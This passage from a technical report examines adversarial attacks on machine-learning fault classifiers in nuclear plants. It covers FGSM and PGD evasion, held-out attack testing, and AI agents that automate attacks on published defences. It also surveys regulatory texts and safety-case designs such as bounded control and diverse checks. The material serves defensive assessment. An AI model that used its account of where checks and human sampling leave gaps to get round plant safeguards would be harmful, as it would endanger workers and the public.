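The limit does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random. The 100-reading linear fault classifier introduced at the start shows how large the difference can be. A real fault scores 4, and each reading can move by 0.1. If the signs of the changes are random, the fault disappears only when at least 70 of the 100 changes push the score down, which has a probability of about 0.00004. The classifier therefore has an 89% chance of passing 3,000 such trials without a failure, but FGSM hides the fault on the first attempt.

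Carlini and colleagues note that even a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. They recommend worst-case tests for ordinary reliability too, because if a capable attacker cannot make the system fail, chance variation is unlikely to.

Test results can bound the success rate of a particular attack. If PGD with fixed settings fails on each of 200 independently chosen fault windows, its success rate on similar windows is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. A different attack, or PGD with more steps, could still succeed on all 200.

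Proofs cover every attack method within their norm and budget, but only for the inputs that the engineer has checked. Random sampling can limit the uncertainty about the rest. If 3,000 independently sampled fault windows all have a valid proof, then at most about 0.1% of similar windows lack one, with 95% confidence. An attacker could still wait for an unusual operating state that the sample didn't include.

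### Attacks that the designer did not expect

A defence can do well on every attack its designer thought of and still fail on others. One way to estimate this risk is to keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only in the final test. Carlini and colleagues suggest rotations, shifts and common kinds of image damage for this purpose, and warn that training on them would defeat the purpose of the test. For a plant, the equivalents could be delayed signals, slow drift and replayed recordings, like those in the Argonne sodium-loop study.

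Kang and colleagues offer a fair way to choose the sizes of such attacks. A model trained against the smallest size should be about as accurate on clean data as an ordinary model. The largest size should sharply reduce accuracy even after adversarial training, or change the images enough to confuse people. They doubled the size at each step between these limits. They also used more search steps in testing than in training (50 instead of 10 for most attacks) so that PGD would converge, meaning that further steps would barely strengthen the attack.

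For a fault classifier, the upper limit on attack strength could be the point where an experienced operator can no longer tell which fault the readings show. Errors beyond that point are weak evidence about the classifier's robustness. No list of attacks is complete, but a large drop in accuracy on the held-out attacks would be a clear warning that the defence has learned to resist only particular attacks.

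### Automating the adaptive attack

A major obstacle to adaptive testing is the expert time it takes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers that proposed new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. In the 2018 re-examination of conference defences, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

AI agents that write and run code could take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether they can break published defences without human help. In its first results, agents did far better on simplified exercises than on researchers' original code, so part of the difficulty was handling untidy software. Those agents used models from early 2025. AI systems have since become much better at programming, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

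An assessor can easily verify an agent's successful attack by running the altered inputs through the model and checking that they stay within the budget. An agent's failure to find an attack, like a human expert's, is much weaker evidence about the defence. Agents could therefore help a plant reject weak defences cheaply before it pays specialists to examine the rest. Attackers can use the same agents, so a defence that relies on adaptive attacks being hard work to write will protect less as the agents improve.

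## What nuclear and industrial rules require

A nuclear operator has to show that the plant as a whole is safe, which can mean assuming that a machine-learning model used there will sometimes be wrong. The main AI documents from the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators set no pass mark for robustness to adversarial attacks and don't list which ones assessors should test.

### The nuclear regulators

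The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and that no regulator has to accept an AI system just because another has.

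They explicitly mention adversarial attack only once, in a passage saying that monitoring may include "a mechanism for detecting and alerting to potential adversarial attacks". Their examples are anomaly detection, intrusion detection and access control. They also warn that an attacker could exploit a system's training data, but they don't ask for a test against either kind of attack. Anomaly detection offers limited protection because detectors often fail against attackers who know about them.

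The three regulators make two other statements that matter more to an assessor. They write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and they consider it impossible to gain much assurance of an AI system's safety from testing alone. An operator therefore can't use a union accuracy of 0.72 the way an engineer uses a pump's failure rate. The 0.72 holds only for the attacks and budgets in the test.

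British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, who must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". This binding duty also applies to plants that use AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and four nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of machine learning. ONR found no fundamental conflict with the existing rules, though it says the report isn't a formal regulatory position.

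ONR is blunter about attacks than the joint principles, warning that "AI systems are uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks". It calls for rigorous records of where outside data, models and software came from, and for strict checks on suppliers. These controls mainly address poisoning and do little about evasion. ONR also holds the operator legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the model, so the operator needs people who can judge the contractor's robustness claims.

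The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. Its ordinary licensing rules therefore still apply. The NRC web page summarising this work doesn't mention adversarial attacks, and rules broad enough to cover AI can still give an assessor little help with an evasion attack.

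The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance that countries can choose to adopt. ONR describes the agency's main publication on AI in nuclear power as a broad introduction to current uses, data, life-cycle management and the human interface. In April 2026, the IAEA was still preparing a further document on the safety and security implications of AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's computer-security guides cover computer systems in general. One of them, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), sorts systems into security levels and zones, with stricter controls where a compromise would do more harm. These levels and zones affect what an attacker can reach, and so which attacks an assessor has to test, but they don't measure a model's robustness.

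### NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is more useful for planning a test. For predictive models, the type used to diagnose faults, it lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. NIST says it also covers the limits of some existing mitigations. When NIST published an earlier edition, it told developers that there was "no foolproof defense".

The taxonomy identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have held up best, though each reduces accuracy or requires more computing time. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no threshold, but an assessor can still use it as a checklist and ask a supplier who tested only evasion why an attacker could not use poisoning.

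The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it, and Part 2 (2023) gives a method for using formal proofs. The series concerns how a trained network responds to input changes, so it is little help with poisoning. The engineer also chooses which property to prove, so a company could follow Part 2 and prove robustness to tiny L-infinity changes without learning how the network responds when one sensor reading changes a lot.

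Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that is both binding and specific about attacks. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and doesn't explicitly require a test for each type of attack, although a supplier would struggle to show that its measures work without such tests. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the supplier tested, so a plant operator can ask for this information.

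The EU AI Act counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A classifier that only advises operators may or may not meet this definition.

The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed both dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

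| Text | Attacks named | Tests against several attacks | Pass mark | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear principles | Adversarial attacks in general, misuse of training data | Not required | None | No |
| ONR's sandbox report | Adversarial attacks in general | Not required | None | No, but the duty to reduce risk is |
| NRC's AI web page | None | Not required | None | No, but the licensing rules are |
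| NIST taxonomy | Evasion, poisoning, privacy | Not required | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Changes to a trained network's input | Not required | The user sets it | Not in itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality | Not expressly required | None | Yes, for high-risk systems |

A supplier could satisfy most of these texts with a single FGSM test, or without testing any attack, so a requirement to test against multiple attacks has to come from the operator's own safety case.

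### Planning for a wrong answer

A safety case is a documented argument, built from claims and supporting evidence, that a plant's risks are acceptable. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes how to develop one for an autonomous robot on a British nuclear site and presents a case for a hypothetical robot that uses AI. The ONR project organised its trial cases around three claims: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

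None of the three claims mentions attackers, but each can cover them. For a fault classifier, the requirements would specify what an attacker can reach and how far they could move each reading. Evidence for the second claim would include the attack tests, and evidence for the third would include new tests after any retraining.

The third claim is much harder to support for a model that keeps learning while in use, because, unlike a frozen model, it does not stay the same as the one the assessor attacked. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, points out that the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

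British assessors also look for "independent confidence building measures", which are checks by people outside the development team. An adaptive attack by an outside team would be a suitable check, because designers have often overrated their own defences.

The second claim may still fail because nobody can rule out an attack that the testers didn't think of, so the case has to rely on other parts of the plant. The three regulators suggest conventional components that limit what the AI can do and independent systems that deal with the consequences if the AI fails.

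Suppose a wrong output can start a dangerous sequence of events, and a separate protection system fails to stop it once in 10,000 times. The expected number of accidents a year is the number of such outputs divided by 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

| Wrong outputs that need the protection system | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| One every ten years | 0.00001 |
| One a year | 0.0001 |
| One a week | 0.005 |

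If the operator's target is 0.00001 accidents a year, the model must not trigger the protection system more than once a decade. No test can show that an attacked model will stay below that rate, because the attacker chooses how often to attack. But a conventional switch could disconnect the model the first time the protection system acts, and keep it disconnected until engineers have investigated. Each attack then has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, provided that the attacker can't also interfere with the protection system or the switch.

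A model with no safety function can use up this margin too. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, so does the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often.

Diversity means adding a second component that works differently, so that one attack is less likely to fool both. In one of ONR's waste-sorting examples, a model uses a camera to pick out certain items, and a gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks their radioactivity. Altering the camera image doesn't affect the gamma reading. But ONR describes the detector as checking only the items the model has identified. If nothing measures the rest, the detector can correct a wrong selection but can't find an item the model missed. The model currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to pick out. The existing manual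 process, which combines human inspection with gamma checks, sends no waste to the wrong place.

Human confirmation can have the same gap. In ONR's other use case, one model looks for defects in X-ray-style images of welds and another decides which defects need action. A qualified radiographer reviews every image the models flag as having an actionable defect but only a sample of those they clear, which protects well against false alarms but poorly against missed defects, the more dangerous error. An attack that hides a defect puts the image among the cleared ones. If the radiographer samples 5% of those, the chance of finding one hidden defect is 5%, and the chance of finding at least one of ten is about 40%.

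The target for the weld models is to detect 90% of actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence. Detecting the defects in all of 29 randomly chosen defective welds would be enough to demonstrate this, but it would not show how the models perform on images that someone had altered.

### Advice or control

None of these regulators would rely on machine learning alone to protect a reactor today, though they don't propose banning it from control. They differ more in how much they emphasise limits around a model as a way to make up for missing evidence about the model itself.

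The main reason to keep machine learning in advisory roles is that people have time to check its output. The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. A tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system can do serious harm if it is wrong, but someone can check its output first. An algorithm that optimises reactor control may act before anyone can check it, so either it has to work or something more robust has to contain the failure.

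They add that the consequences of failure could be so high in some applications that AI would be "very challenging to justify". According to ONR's summary, research it commissioned found no suitable way to assure safety and security where a failure would have significant consequences.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also for ONR, rates advisory systems as low risk, systems with limited control as medium and fully autonomous systems as high, but warns that an advisory system could still be high-risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. The three regulators worry that people will stop checking a system that is usually right. An attacker would benefit if a model that operators had trusted for years gave one wrong diagnosis during a real fault.

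A second rating in the same route map combines the effect of a failure with how easily anyone would notice it.

| Failure | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard counts plausible but wrong answers as undetectable failures, and these are what a good evasion attack produces. A classifier whose ordinary mistakes are obvious could belong in the top row in normal use and in the bottom row under attack, so rating it by its ordinary mistakes would understate the risk.

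The argument for bounded control starts from the regulators' principles. If conventional components keep every output within a safe range, the operator can trust those components rather than the AI. Adelard recommends developing and trialling methods for systems with no more than limited control before attempting full autonomy. ONR says it wants a gradual move towards more autonomous and more safety-significant uses, and reports signs that a suitable design could make some of them demonstrably safe.

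Leaving AI out also has a downside. The three regulators describe a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material, where a machine could do the work instead of people. The risk of the AI damaging the enclosure may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid.

The weak point of bounded control is the safe range. Suppose a model may move a temperature set point by at most 0.5 °C every ten minutes. An attacker who controls the model's input could still move the set point by 24 °C in an eight-hour shift, so the design also needs a limit on the total change. The right limit may depend on the state of the plant, and if the limiting component reads that state from the same sensors as the model, one false reading can cause errors in both.

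Bounded control is justifiable when engineers can work out the limits without the model, enforce them with separate instruments, and show that any sequence of outputs within them is safe. An attack could then waste fuel or cause an unnecessary shutdown, but safety wouldn't depend on the model's robustness. If any of those conditions isn't met, safety does depend on the model's robustness, and the regulators don't accept testing alone as sufficient evidence of it.

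Whether a system is labelled "advisory" is a poor guide to its safety. A controller with hard limits may be safer than an advisory system whose operators see only readings the attacker has altered. A better test is whether a check the attacker can't reach will catch a wrong output in time.

ONR notes that examples of AI in operation are limited, particularly for safety-related functions, and suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing any that prove unnecessarily burdensome. This is sensible for ordinary errors because operators can count them. But after several years without an attack, the controls against attacks would look unnecessary too, and removing them would leave the plant relying on robustness that nobody had demonstrated.
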